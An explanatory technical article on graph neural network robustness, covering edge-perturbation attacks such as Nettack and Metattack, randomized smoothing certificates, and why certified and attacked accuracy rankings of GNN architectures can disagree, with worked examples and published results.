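# Why certified and empirical robustness rankings of graph neural networks can disagree

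## Graph neural networks, attacks and certificates

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. It classifies nodes, or whole graphs, by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. People use GNNs on social networks, payment records, protein interactions and document collections, and in some of these applications people have reason to tamper with the edges. For example, a fraudster might add fake friendships to change how a model labels an account.

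Researchers can score a model's robustness to such tampering by attacking it and counting the nodes it still classifies correctly, or by proving that no change up to a given size alters a prediction. Such a proof is called a certificate. The two scores sometimes rank the same models differently because attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while certificates give a lower bound.

### Node classification on a citation graph

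*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the usual undefended baseline in this field. One of its test sets was Cora, a citation network with 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it, and each paper belongs to one of seven classes. The model receives all the features and links but only 20 labels per class, and has to predict the remaining labels.

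A GCN does this in layers. In one layer, every node v replaces its feature vector h with a weighted mix of its own vector and those of its neighbours:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, h_u W\Big)$$

Here N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative values to zero. This step is called message passing. Suppose a paper has three neighbours, each of which also has three neighbours. The paper's own vector and its neighbours' vectors then each have weight 1/4. If an attacker links the paper to another one that also has three neighbours, the new vector has weight 1/5, so one false citation has a lot of influence. Two layers let information travel two links, so an attacker can also change the prediction for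 a paper without changing that paper or any of its own links.

Mixing information from neighbours helps when connected nodes tend to share a class, a tendency called homophily (the opposite is heterophily). Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, measure homophily as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. With seven classes of equal size and edges placed at random, that fraction would be about 0.14.

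Comparing a GCN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that uses only a node's own features, shows how much the edges contribute to accuracy. On Cora, Kipf and Welling measured 55.1% accuracy for the MLP and 81.5% for the GCN. On Pubmed, a larger citation network, they measured 71.4% and 79.0%. The MLP is also a useful baseline for robustness because changes to the edges cannot affect it. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore treat any certified accuracy below the MLP's as trivial.

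### Threat models

A robustness score means little without a threat model, the statement of what an attacker may change, how much, and when. Formally it is a set of allowed graphs around the clean one. If E is the clean set of edges and Ẽ the altered set, the allowed graphs with budget r are

$$\mathcal{B}_r(G) = \{\tilde{G} : |\tilde{E} \,\triangle\, E| \le r\}$$

where △ picks out the edges that occur in one set but not in the other. An insertion or a deletion uses up one unit of budget, and moving an edge uses up two. The set grows very quickly. Cora's nodes form about 3.67 million pairs, so there are roughly 6.7 trillion ways to change exactly two of them, and nobody can check them one at a time.

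Edge additions and deletions should have separate budgets because they differ in number and effect. In Cora, an attacker could delete 5,429 links or add links between some 3.66 million unlinked pairs. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) describes an added edge as an extra data point in the neighbourhood aggregation, and a single extreme point can shift a sum or a mean arbitrarily far. An attacker who can only link existing papers has less freedom, since the extreme point must already be in the graph. A deletion can only remove a data point. Some certificates therefore use a grid of addition and deletion radii instead of a single number. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) plots certified accuracy this way, though for changes to node features.

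Attacks also differ in when they change the graph. An evasion attack changes it after training, while the model's weights stay fixed, and a poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) scored the same altered graphs both ways, first with the fixed model and then with a retrained one. With one edge change per target, the Nettack method made undefended models misclassify 27.76% of targets in evasion and 32.48% in poisoning, averaged over three homophilous graphs and four models.

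Finally, an attack can aim at one node (a targeted or local attack) or at accuracy over the whole graph (a global attack). In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) allowed local attacks as many edge changes as the target node has neighbours, and gave global evasion attacks a budget of 5% of all edges. On a graph like Cora, that is perhaps three or four changes for a local attack and about 270 for a global one.

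### How Nettack and Metattack choose edges

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduces Nettack, which attacks one target node at a time. Nettack trains a substitute model, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers, so that the effect of changing any single edge is quick to compute. For each edge it may add or delete, it computes how far the highest-scoring wrong class would then exceed the target's current class. It makes the change with the largest margin and repeats the search on the altered graph until the budget runs out. A statistical test excludes changes that would noticeably disturb the graph's degree distribution (a node's degree is its number of neighbours). The attacker then applies the real model to the altered graph, which makes this a transfer attack.

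*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a global poisoning attack that treats the graph as a hyperparameter and tunes it to make the trained model worse. Metattack trains a substitute model for 100 steps and differentiates the attacker's loss back through all of them. This estimates, for every pair of nodes, how much adding or deleting the edge between them would hurt the model after training. Metattack changes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the substitute, and repeats. Since the attacker cannot see the test labels, it uses the substitute's predictions instead.

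On Cora-ML, a close relative of Cora, changing 5% of the edges this way raised the GCN's error from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, another citation network, the same budget made the GCN less accurate than a classifier that ignored the graph. The damage came through training. With a quarter of Cora-ML's edges altered, the accuracy of a model trained on the clean graph fell only from 85% to 83%, whereas a model trained on the poisoned graph classified about half the nodes correctly, even when Zügner and Günnemann restored the clean graph. Evasion and poisoning scores for the same altered graph can thus differ widely.

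About 80% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were insertions, and 71.4% of all changes were insertions between nodes of different classes. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues proved that for a simplified linear GNN on a homophilous graph, a single edge change increases the attacker's loss only if it reduces homophily. Not every change that reduces homophily increases the loss, and many do little harm.

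Both methods are greedy, committing to one edge at a time. This is convenient because an attack with a large budget contains the attacks for all smaller budgets, but Mujkanovic and colleagues observe that greedy attacks tend to be relatively weak. Unlike an adaptive attack, neither method takes a particular defence into account.

### What a certificate proves

A failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would have succeeded. Certificates address this by covering every allowed graph. One method for certifying against edge changes splits the edges into many groups by a fixed rule, trains a separate GNN on each group, and takes a majority vote. Gosch and colleagues use a refined version of it. Adding or deleting one edge affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote and narrows the winning class's lead by at most two. If that class leads by 31 votes, no set of 15 edge changes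 can overturn the result.

Other certificates work on the network's equations. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, consider the smallest lead that a node's class keeps over each rival class across all allowed changes. If that lead is positive for every rival, the prediction is stable. Computing it exactly is too hard, so they solve an easier problem that gives a lower bound. A positive bound for every rival still proves stability, but a negative bound is inconclusive, so some stable nodes go without a certificate.

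Their method covers changes to node features rather than edges, but it gives a good picture of the gap this leaves. With 12 feature changes allowed on Cora-ML, they certified 54% of nodes as stable and found actual counterexamples for about a quarter. The true share of stable nodes therefore lies between 54% and roughly 75%. For Citeseer the range runs from 17% to about a third. (These shares count stable predictions whether right or wrong; certified accuracy also requires the prediction to be correct.)

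### The inequality and its conditions

Certificates and attacks thus approach the same unknown from opposite sides:

**certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy**

Worst-case accuracy here means the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly on every allowed graph. If a node's prediction is correct and provably stable, it is correct on every allowed graph. If a prediction is correct on every allowed graph, it is correct on the one the attacker found. Averaging over nodes, certified accuracy is therefore at most worst-case accuracy, which is at most accuracy under the attack.

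Research on image classifiers relies on the same ordering. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes verified accuracy as a lower bound that holds whatever the adversary does, while empirical robust accuracy refers to a fixed set of attacks. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) adds that a stronger attack lowers the reported accuracy and so gives a tighter upper bound.

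The inequality has conditions, and published comparisons do not always meet them.

Certified and empirical scores are comparable only if they describe the same classifier. A voting ensemble is a different classifier from the single GCN it replaces. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues found that an ensemble built by plain edge splitting was less accurate than an MLP even before any attack. Tuning also affects measured robustness. When Ngo and colleagues ran one poisoning attack on tuned and untuned copies of the same architecture, the attack's success rate differed by 15.27% on average.

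Certificates and attacks must also cover the same nodes for their results to be comparable. Studies of targeted attacks commonly follow Nettack's original procedure, which selects 40 correctly classified nodes, some by confidence and others at random. This selection can miss nodes with many neighbours, which are hard to attack. Ngo and colleagues recorded misclassification rates of only 5% to 28% on such nodes, with no defence in place. A certificate computed over all test nodes and an attack on 40 selected ones therefore bound different quantities.

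Accuracy under attack is a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy only if the attacker's graph lies inside the certified set. Attacks with extra restrictions, such as Nettack's degree test, still meet this condition. However, an attack that changes 270 edges is irrelevant to a certificate for three, and a certificate against evasion doesn't guarantee any accuracy after poisoning. Even when the budgets match, worst-case accuracy as defined above lets the attacker choose a different graph for each node, while a global attack must use one graph against all nodes. Accuracy under a global attack is therefore still an upper bound, but the gap is wider.

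The last condition is statistical. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. It estimates the votes by sampling, so each certificate can be wrong with a small probability that the user sets in advance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) therefore calls its reported figure "approximate" certified accuracy. Certificates that involve no sampling avoid this problem. For example, the one in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) holds with probability 1.

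### Why two correct rankings can disagree

Suppose all the conditions hold for two models. Model A has a certified accuracy of 30% and an attacked accuracy of 70%, while model B has 40% and 60%. B ranks first by certified accuracy and A by attacked accuracy. These rankings don't contradict each other because A's worst-case accuracy lies somewhere between 30% and 70%, and B's between 40% and 60%. The true values could be 65% for A and 45% for B, or 35% for A and 55% for B, so the true order is unknown.

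A stronger attack or a tighter proof could settle which model is more robust. If a stronger attack lowered A's accuracy to 38%, B would be ahead, because B's accuracy is certified to stay at or above 40%. If a tighter proof raised A's certified accuracy to 62%, A would be ahead. In general, the two scores establish which of two models is more robust only when one model's certified accuracy exceeds the other's attacked accuracy.

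Certified and empirical rankings can disagree because the two measures are loose bounds on the same quantity. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) gives an example outside graphs, where attackers alter one region of an image. Across a set of related models, attacked accuracy was highly correlated with clean accuracy but not with certified accuracy, even though certified and attacked accuracy were both bounds on robustness to the same kind of attack.

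Rankings can also disagree because the scores measure different quantities. Suppose model A's exact robust accuracy is 65% under two additions and 50% under two deletions, while model B's is 55% and 60%. A then ranks first for additions and B for deletions, and stronger attacks or tighter proofs cannot remove the disagreement because these values are already exact. The same problem arises when one score measures robustness to evasion and the other to poisoning, or when the certificate applies to a voting classifier and the attack to a single network. Real comparisons may well combine this problem with loose bounds. However, loose bounds cannot explain why a model's certified accuracy is higher than its accuracy under attack. In that case, either the scores measure different things or, if the certificate relies on sampling, there is a chance error.

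For more than two models, a rank correlation expresses how far two orders agree. Spearman's coefficient is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact reversal. With n models and no ties, and with d the difference between a model's two ranks, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Adding two invented models to A and B gives:

| Model | Attacked accuracy (rank) | Certified accuracy (rank) | d² |
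|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% (1) | 30% (4) | 9 |
| B | 60% (2) | 40% (3) | 1 |
| C | 55% (3) | 50% (1) | 4 |
| D | 48% (4) | 45% (2) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so the coefficient is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8, close to a complete reversal. All eight percentages can still be correct. Only one of the six pairs can be ordered from these scores. C beats D, because C's floor of 50% is above D's ceiling of 48%. The coefficient also ignores the size of the gaps between models, and with only four models it can easily be this low by chance. Of the 24 possible orders, 4 give −0.8 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would produce a coefficient in that range one time in six.

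## What a randomized smoothing certificate can and cannot measure

Geisler et al. and Zhu et al. both certify their models by randomized smoothing. The method works for any GNN, so it is convenient for ranking very different architectures. But it uses only how often a model predicts each class on randomly altered graphs, which limits what the score can measure.

### The algorithm

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* adds Gaussian noise to images. An edge is either there or not, so a version for graphs has to flip edges at random instead. Flipping every pair of nodes with the same probability would ruin the graph. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, calculate that on Cora-ML a flip probability of only 1% would add about 28 random edges per node, while the average node has 6 real ones. They therefore use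 a large probability for deleting edges and a small one for adding them ("sparsity-aware" smoothing). Geisler and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues set these to 0.4 and 0.001. For one node, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph by deleting each edge with probability 0.4 and adding each absent edge with probability 0.001, all independently.
2. Run the base model (the trained GNN) on the copy and record the class it gives the node. Repeat this many times. The class with the most votes is the prediction of the smoothed model. Bojchevski and colleagues use 1,000 copies to find that class and a million more to estimate its share of the votes.
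3. Turn the vote count into a lower bound p on the true share, here with 99% confidence.
4. Consider every conceivable classifier that gives the top class a share of p on noisy copies of the clean graph. Find the one that gives it the smallest share on noisy copies of the attacked graph. If even that share exceeds one half, no attack of this size can change the smoothed model's prediction.

With φ for the random noise, G for the clean graph, G̃ for the attacked one and y for the top class, step 4 computes

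$$\rho = \min_{h}\ \Pr[h(\varphi(\tilde G)) = y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[h(\varphi(G)) = y] = p$$

The search over all possible classifiers h reduces to a short calculation. The noise treats every pair of nodes independently, so only the pairs that the attacker changed help to tell the two graphs apart. Bojchevski and colleagues show that for r_a additions and r_d deletions, all possible noisy graphs fall into r_a + r_d + 1 groups. Within a group, the probability of getting a graph from G divided by the probability of getting it from G̃ is the same for every graph. The worst classifier votes for y on the groups with the highest ratio first and continues until those votes make up the share p under G, which leaves y with the smallest possible share after the attack.

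With the noise fixed, a node's certified radius depends only on its vote share. The calculation doesn't use the size of the graph or the architecture of the GNN, so two nodes with the same share get the same radius whatever model produced the votes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the same property for smoothing in general.

### Why additions are harder to certify than deletions

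Suppose the attacker deletes a single edge e. A noisy copy of the clean graph contains e with probability 0.6. A noisy copy of the attacked graph contains it only if the noise happens to put it back, which has probability 0.001. The worst classifier therefore votes for the top class whenever e is present. This uses up 0.6 of its share but is worth only 0.001 after the attack. The rest of the share, p − 0.6, has to go to copies without e. Such copies make up 0.4 of the total before the attack and 0.999 after it, so the top class keeps its majority if

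$$0.001 + (p - 0.6)\cdot\frac{0.999}{0.4} > 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.7998$$

If the attacker adds e instead, a noisy copy contains it with probability 0.001 before the attack and 0.6 after it. The worst classifier now votes for the top class whenever e is absent, which uses up 0.999 of its share and is worth 0.4 after the attack. The condition becomes

$$0.4 + (p - 0.999)\cdot\frac{0.6}{0.001} > 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.99917$$

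Certifying a prediction against one edge deletion thus requires 80% of the votes, and certifying it against one addition requires 99.92%. The threshold for additions is higher because the noise rarely adds any particular edge e. A rival class could win all the copies that contain e and no others, which would give it fewer than one vote in a thousand on the clean graph and up to 60% on the attacked one. The vote count doesn't show which copies the dissenting votes came from, so the certificate has to allow for this possibility.

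A second added edge raises the required share only slightly. Both new edges survive the noise in only 36% of copies, so to win a majority a rival class also needs many of the copies that contain just one of them. About 0.2% of the noisy copies of the clean graph contain one. With three added edges, at least two survive in 65% of copies, so a rival can win a majority using only copies that contain two or more. About three in a million noisy copies of the clean graph contain that many, which raises the required share to 0.999998.

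These figures are for the two-class form of the certificate, which assumes that all the remaining votes could go to a single rival class. Bojchevski and colleagues also derive a multi-class form, which bounds each rival separately, and use it in all their experiments. The multi-class form helps most when the remaining votes are spread across several rivals. The last column below applies it to seven classes, as in Cora, with the remaining votes split evenly among the six rivals. Neither column accounts for sampling error.

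| Change | Share needed, two-class form | Share needed, seven classes with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| One deletion | 0.7998 | 0.657 |
| Two deletions | 0.9198 | 0.863 |
| One addition | 0.99917 | 0.9960 |
| Two additions | 0.99942 | 0.9990 |
| Three additions | 0.999998 | 0.999994 |

The multi-class form makes deletions much easier to certify, but certifying additions still requires almost all the random samples to be assigned the same class. The gain is smaller in practice because bounding several classes' vote shares at once requires wider confidence intervals. For changes to node features on Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues found that the multi-class form certified only 1.2 percentage points more nodes on average, and that the two-class form did better at large radii.

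### The largest radius any model can reach

If all n samples agree, the lower bound on the true share, with error probability α, is α^(1/n), which is still below 1. For a million samples and α = 0.01, the bound is 1 − 0.0000046. Certifying three additions requires a share of at least 1 − 0.0000020, so this procedure cannot certify them for any model.

The multi-class form has the same limitation. With seven classes and a million samples, a rival class that receives no votes still has an upper bound of 6.6 millionths on its probability. Copies with two or more of the three added edges make up only 3 millionths on the clean graph, so the certificate must allow for the rival winning all of them, which would give it 65% of the votes after the attack. At 99% confidence, certifying three additions would take about 2.3 million unanimous votes in the two-class form and 3.3 million in the seven-class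 form.

If the noise only adds edges and never deletes any, the limit is even lower. An edge the attacker adds then stays in every noisy copy, and certifying r additions requires a vote share above 1 − 0.001^r/2. That is 0.9995 for one addition and 0.9999995 for two, so a million samples are too few to certify two. A unanimous vote can certify far more deletions, up to twelve with the usual mixture of noise.

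The best published results are close to these limits. Zhu and colleagues report the average certified radius, which is the largest certified number of additions (or deletions) averaged over the nodes that the smoothed model classifies correctly. Their highest averages for additions are 1.92 with mixed noise, where the limit is 2, and 0.98 with addition-only noise, where the limit is 1. Both come from APPNP on FB100, a Facebook friendship network. APPNP is a GNN that classifies each node from its own features and then spreads the predictions along the edges. An average of 1.92 means that at least 92% of the correctly classified nodes have the maximum radius.

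Such a result doesn't show whether the smoothed APPNP would withstand three additions or thirty. A model that ignored the edges would be immune to any number of additions, yet its certified radius would still be 2. The limit also makes strong models' certified results similar, so small differences between them are weak evidence of how their robustness to larger attacks compares.

Other kinds of smoothing have similar limits. For images, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* notes that certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, describe a limit that more samples cannot remove. If the noise hides each node's features with probability q and the attacker controls k nodes, a certificate requires q^k > 0.5. Certifying against three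 attacker-controlled nodes therefore requires hiding the features of more than 79% of nodes, on average, in each noisy copy.

### Accumulated certifications

Mixed noise gives every node a grid of certified pairs instead of a single radius. Geisler and colleagues introduced accumulated certifications (AC) to reduce the grid to one number. Let R(r_a, r_d) be the share of nodes that the smoothed model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for r_a additions together with r_d deletions. Then

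$$AC = -R(0,0) + \sum_{r_a,\, r_d} R(r_a, r_d)$$

R(0,0) is the smoothed model's accuracy, and subtracting it leaves only the pairs that involve an attack. If only one kind of change counts, AC equals accuracy times the average certified radius. For example, Zhu and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.27% and an average radius of 0.95 for APPNP on Cora with addition-only noise. The product is 0.69, which matches the AC in the same table.

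With mixed noise, the thresholds determine how much each correctly classified node contributes. In the two-class form, a node whose lower bound is 90% is certified against one deletion and adds 1 to the total, which is then divided by the number of nodes. A node at 99% adds 4, one at 99.95% adds 9, and one with a million unanimous votes adds 24. The last twentieth of a percentage point can therefore add 15, more than the 9 added by everything below it. A model whose votes are almost unanimous on half the nodes and much more divided on the rest can have a much higher AC than one with fairly large majorities on all of them.

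AC mainly rewards robustness to edge deletions. Of the 24 pairs, twelve consist of deletions alone, ten combine deletions with one or two additions, and only two consist of additions alone. Attackers, however, mostly add edges. Zhu and colleagues found that additions made up between 99.33% and 100% of Nettack's effective single-edge changes on five graphs.

Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a graph may already contain edges added by an attacker, in which case the clean graph is a few deletions away. A certificate for that many deletions proves that the smoothed model would make the same prediction on the clean graph, which is useful to someone who has received a suspicious graph. The usual benchmark, however, certifies the clean graph and then attacks it, and a deletion radius gives no protection there against added edges.

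AC also depends on the number of samples and the confidence level, which are unrelated to the model. Geisler and colleagues used 10,000 samples at 95% confidence. With those settings, a node whose votes are unanimous adds at most 11 to AC in the two-class form, instead of 24. Certifying a node against two additions then allows at most one dissenting vote in 10,000 in the two-class form, and none in the seven-class form.

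The certificate also depends on the noise. For changes to the word features of Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues certified a GCN for an average of 9.99 deletions and 3.38 additions when the noise deleted words with probability 0.6 and added them with probability 0.01. Raising the deletion probability to 0.8 increased these averages to 12.65 and 4.94. Also setting the addition probability to zero gave 18.66 deletions and 2.14 additions. All three results are for the same architecture on the same data, so AC values are comparable only between models certified with the same noise, sample size and confidence level.

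### How much of the graph the noise replaces

Zhu and colleagues use the largest connected component of the Cora network, which has 2,485 papers and 5,069 links. An average noisy copy loses about 2,030 of these links and keeps 3,040. The noise also links each of the 3.08 million unlinked pairs with probability 0.001, which adds about 3,080 random links. Roughly half of the links that the base model receives are therefore random.

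An average paper has four links. In a noisy copy of the graph, it keeps between two and three of them and gains about two and a half random ones. Homophily, the share of links that join papers of the same class, is 80% in the clean graph. If the classes were equally large, about 14% of the random links would join papers of the same class, and homophily in a noisy copy would fall to about 47%.

The same two probabilities do very different things to other graphs, because the number of random edges grows with the square of the number of nodes:

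| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Real edges left | Random edges added | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB100 | 2,032 | 78,733 | 47,200 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 3,040 | 3,080 | 50% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 26,600 | 194,000 | 88% |

This may partly explain why APPNP comes closest to the limit on FB100, where the noise leaves the graph mostly recognisable. More generally, a difference in AC between two graphs may come from the noise and have little to do with how vulnerable the models are.

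Adding edges with a lower probability would disturb the graph less but require more agreement among the noisy copies. In one experiment that certified edges and features together, Bojchevski and colleagues used a probability of only 0.00002. On Cora, that would add about 60 random links instead of 3,080. The share of copies that must agree to certify one added edge would rise from 0.9992 to 0.99998, because each particular edge would appear in only one copy in 50,000. A probability of 0.01 would lower the required share to 0.992, but about 30,800 random links would outnumber Cora's remaining ones.

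### The smoothed model is a different classifier

The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the graph, whereas an attack on the base model tests a single run on the actual graph, without noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* describes smoothing as creating a new classifier that isn't itself a neural network. It proves that the smoothed and base models coincide in one case, a two-class linear classifier with Gaussian noise, which is very different from a GNN acting on discrete edges.

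Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates strictly hold only for the smoothed model, but they expect a base model with large certified radii to be more robust and cite the image paper for this link. According to that paper, the base model must classify noisy inputs consistently for the smoothed model to be correct and robust. A good certificate therefore requires the base model to tolerate random noise. Two invented models show that tolerating random noise does not imply resisting edges chosen by an attacker, nor the reverse.

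Suppose a base model classifies a paper correctly unless two particular false links are both present. The noise adds both links in only about one in a million copies, so the vote is almost unanimous and the smoothed model gets a certificate for two additions. The certificate is correct, because if an attacker adds both links, they survive together in only 36% of copies and the right class still wins the vote. However, the same attack makes the base model misclassify the paper.

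A model could give the right answer when at most 1,000 of Cora's links are missing and a wrong one otherwise. No attack limited to 1,000 changes could harm it. But practically every noisy copy is missing about 2,030 links, so the smoothed model is always wrong and its certified accuracy is zero.

Real GNNs are less contrived, but they can differ in the same two ways. Random links point to papers of all classes, so their effects partly cancel out when the model averages over neighbours. An attacker can instead link one target only to papers from the same wrong class. Cora has trillions of possible pairs of added links, and a given pair appears together in about one in a million noisy copies, so the votes carry very little information about any particular attack. They mainly measure how the model performs on a graph with many unrelated errors. A model that relies heavily on a node's own features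 may do well on both tests, while one that needs a mostly accurate graph may withstand a few chosen edges but fail under random noise.

The base and smoothed models can also differ in accuracy. For GCN on Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues measured 82.3% for the base model and 81.6% for the smoothed one. On Cora, Zhu and colleagues found that smoothing lowered GCN's accuracy from 83.1% to 74.4%, but APPNP's by only about one point, from 72.9% to 72.0%. Because the loss varies by model, smoothing can change how models rank even without an attack. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can also differ in robustness.

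The certified and attacked models may also differ in how they were trained. Bojchevski and colleagues trained their base models on noisy inputs, which consistently gave better certificates than ordinary training for feature changes on Cora-ML. If someone certifies a network trained this way but attacks one trained on the clean graph, the two networks have different weights. Bojchevski and colleagues also say that they cannot fairly compare their results with certificates for ordinary GCNs, because unsmoothed models tend to be less robust than their smoothed versions.

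Recent work on smoothing, most of it on Gaussian noise, also distinguishes the base classifier from the smoothed classifier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses separate symbols for the base classifier, its averaged scores and the final vote, and treats the vote as more resistant to attack than the base classifier. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, also says that researchers certify the smoothed classifier.

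*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for any base model but is of little use unless that model is stable under noise, which usually requires training with noise. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also ties the strength of the certificate to how consistently the base classifier predicts under noise. Both papers support reading a smoothing score as a measure of consistency under noise, which the mathematics converts into a guarantee for the vote.

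That guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the base model, so anyone who wants it in practice has to run the GNN on many noisy graphs for every prediction.

Even for the smoothed model, the certificate may greatly understate robustness, because the worst classifier in step 4 need not resemble a GNN. Changing one edge anywhere in the graph may change that classifier's prediction, while a real two-layer GNN responds mostly to edges near the target. Bojchevski and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that their method ignores the correlation between neighbouring nodes' predictions. Scholten and colleagues call black-box smoothing certificates for GNNs overly pessimistic for the same reason, and obtain stronger guarantees against feature changes by accounting for how messages travel through the graph.

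## Studies that attacked and certified the same models

Geisler et al. and Zhu et al. attacked many of the models they certified, so their tables allow a direct comparison of the two rankings. Neither paper gives rank correlations, so the coefficients below are Spearman correlations calculated from the published tables. The certified score is AC under mixed noise (edges deleted with probability 0.4 and added with probability 0.001) unless stated otherwise. Each comparison covers only five to eight models, so the coefficients are imprecise.

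### Defended models on Cora ML

Geisler and colleagues trained two-layer networks on the largest connected component of Cora ML, which has 2,810 papers. They used 20 training labels per class and three random seeds. Besides an ordinary GCN, they tested three published defences. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation. Jaccard-GCN removes edges between papers that share too few words. RGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution, meant to absorb the effect of altered edges.

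They also tested GDC, a general-purpose model that spreads each node's influence over a wider neighbourhood, and their own defence, Soft Medoid GDC. Soft Medoid GDC combines GDC with an average that gives little weight to neighbours unlike the rest. Lowering the temperature T makes this average stricter.

Most of the attacks were transfer attacks at test time. Geisler and colleagues trained every model on the clean graph, altered the graph to harm a substitute GCN, and tested every model on that same altered graph. A model therefore can't score well just because its gradients are of little use to an attacker. But edges chosen to harm a GCN probably harm a GCN most, which makes models that work differently look more robust than they are.

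All values in the table are percentages except AC. The Nettack column is the share of attacks that failed, and the next three columns are accuracy after a number of changes equal to 25% of the number of edges. PGD (projected gradient descent) adjusts many possible edge changes at once. DICE randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between classes. Metattack is the only poisoning attack.

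| Model | Clean accuracy | Nettack failures | PGD | Metattack | DICE | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDC | 82.5 | 15 | 62.4 | 34.2 | 78.9 | 1.98 |
| GCN | 82.3 | 18 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 78.5 | 1.84 |
| RGCN | 79.6 | 35 | 61.3 | 35.9 | 75.2 | 1.46 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 77.7 | 26 | 62.6 | 41.5 | 77.7 | 0.86 |
| SVD-GCN | 77.2 | 64 | 64.1 | 49.6 | 71.0 | 0.84 |
| Soft Medoid GDC, T = 1 | 81.9 | 54 | 65.6 | 43.3 | 80.1 | 4.31 |
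| Soft Medoid GDC, T = 0.5 | 79.6 | 53 | 68.0 | 45.9 | 79.6 | 5.07 |
| Soft Medoid GDC, T = 0.2 | 76.8 | 62 | 71.9 | 47.4 | 77.7 | 5.60 |

SVD-GCN resisted 64% of the Nettack attacks and the plain GCN only 18%, but SVD-GCN has the lowest AC in the table, 0.84 against the GCN's 1.84. For the first five models, the rank correlation between the share of Nettack attacks resisted and AC is −0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders give a value that low. The correlation is still −0.8 when SVD-GCN is excluded, and it is −0.7 for the same five models on Citeseer.

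This near-reversal depends heavily on which models are included. Soft Medoid GDC does well on both scores, and adding its strictest version raises the coefficient from −0.9 to −0.37. Adding all three versions raises it to 0.10, and then removing SVD-GCN raises it to 0.64. A reader who saw only the 0.64 would conclude that the two scores broadly agree.

The choice of attack matters just as much. For the same five models, AC has a correlation of −0.9 with accuracy under Metattack and −0.6 with accuracy under PGD, but +0.9 with accuracy under DICE. One reason may be that AC ranks the five models in exactly the order of their clean accuracy, and the ranking under DICE stays close to that order because DICE does the least damage to most of them. Another possible reason is that DICE chooses its edges at random within its rule about classes, so it resembles smoothing noise more than the other attacks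 do. The results in the table aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart.

Neither of SVD-GCN's scores establishes how robust it is. With addition-only noise, its average certified radius was 0.11, so most correctly classified nodes had no certificate against even one added edge. A harmful edge may or may not exist for those nodes. The Nettack score is doubtful because, as Geisler and colleagues point out, SVD-GCN was designed specifically for Nettack. Mujkanovic and colleagues later did far more damage to it with tailored attacks.

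Geisler and colleagues conclude from the low certified scores that defences designed for specific attacks cannot serve as general defences. That may well be true, but a low AC is weak evidence for it, because the plain GCN also has a low AC and a smoothing certificate can fail for reasons unrelated to any attack on the base model.

### Eight undefended architectures on four graphs

Zhu and colleagues made a larger comparison, of eight architectures with no added defence. Two are the usual baselines, GCN and GAT; GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The other six (APPNP, GPR-GNN, FAGCN, H2GCN, GraphSAGE and CPGNN) process a node's own information separately from its neighbours', which helps on heterophilous graphs. They used four graphs: Cora, Citeseer, FB100 and Snap, a patent citation network in which only 13% of edges join nodes of the same class.

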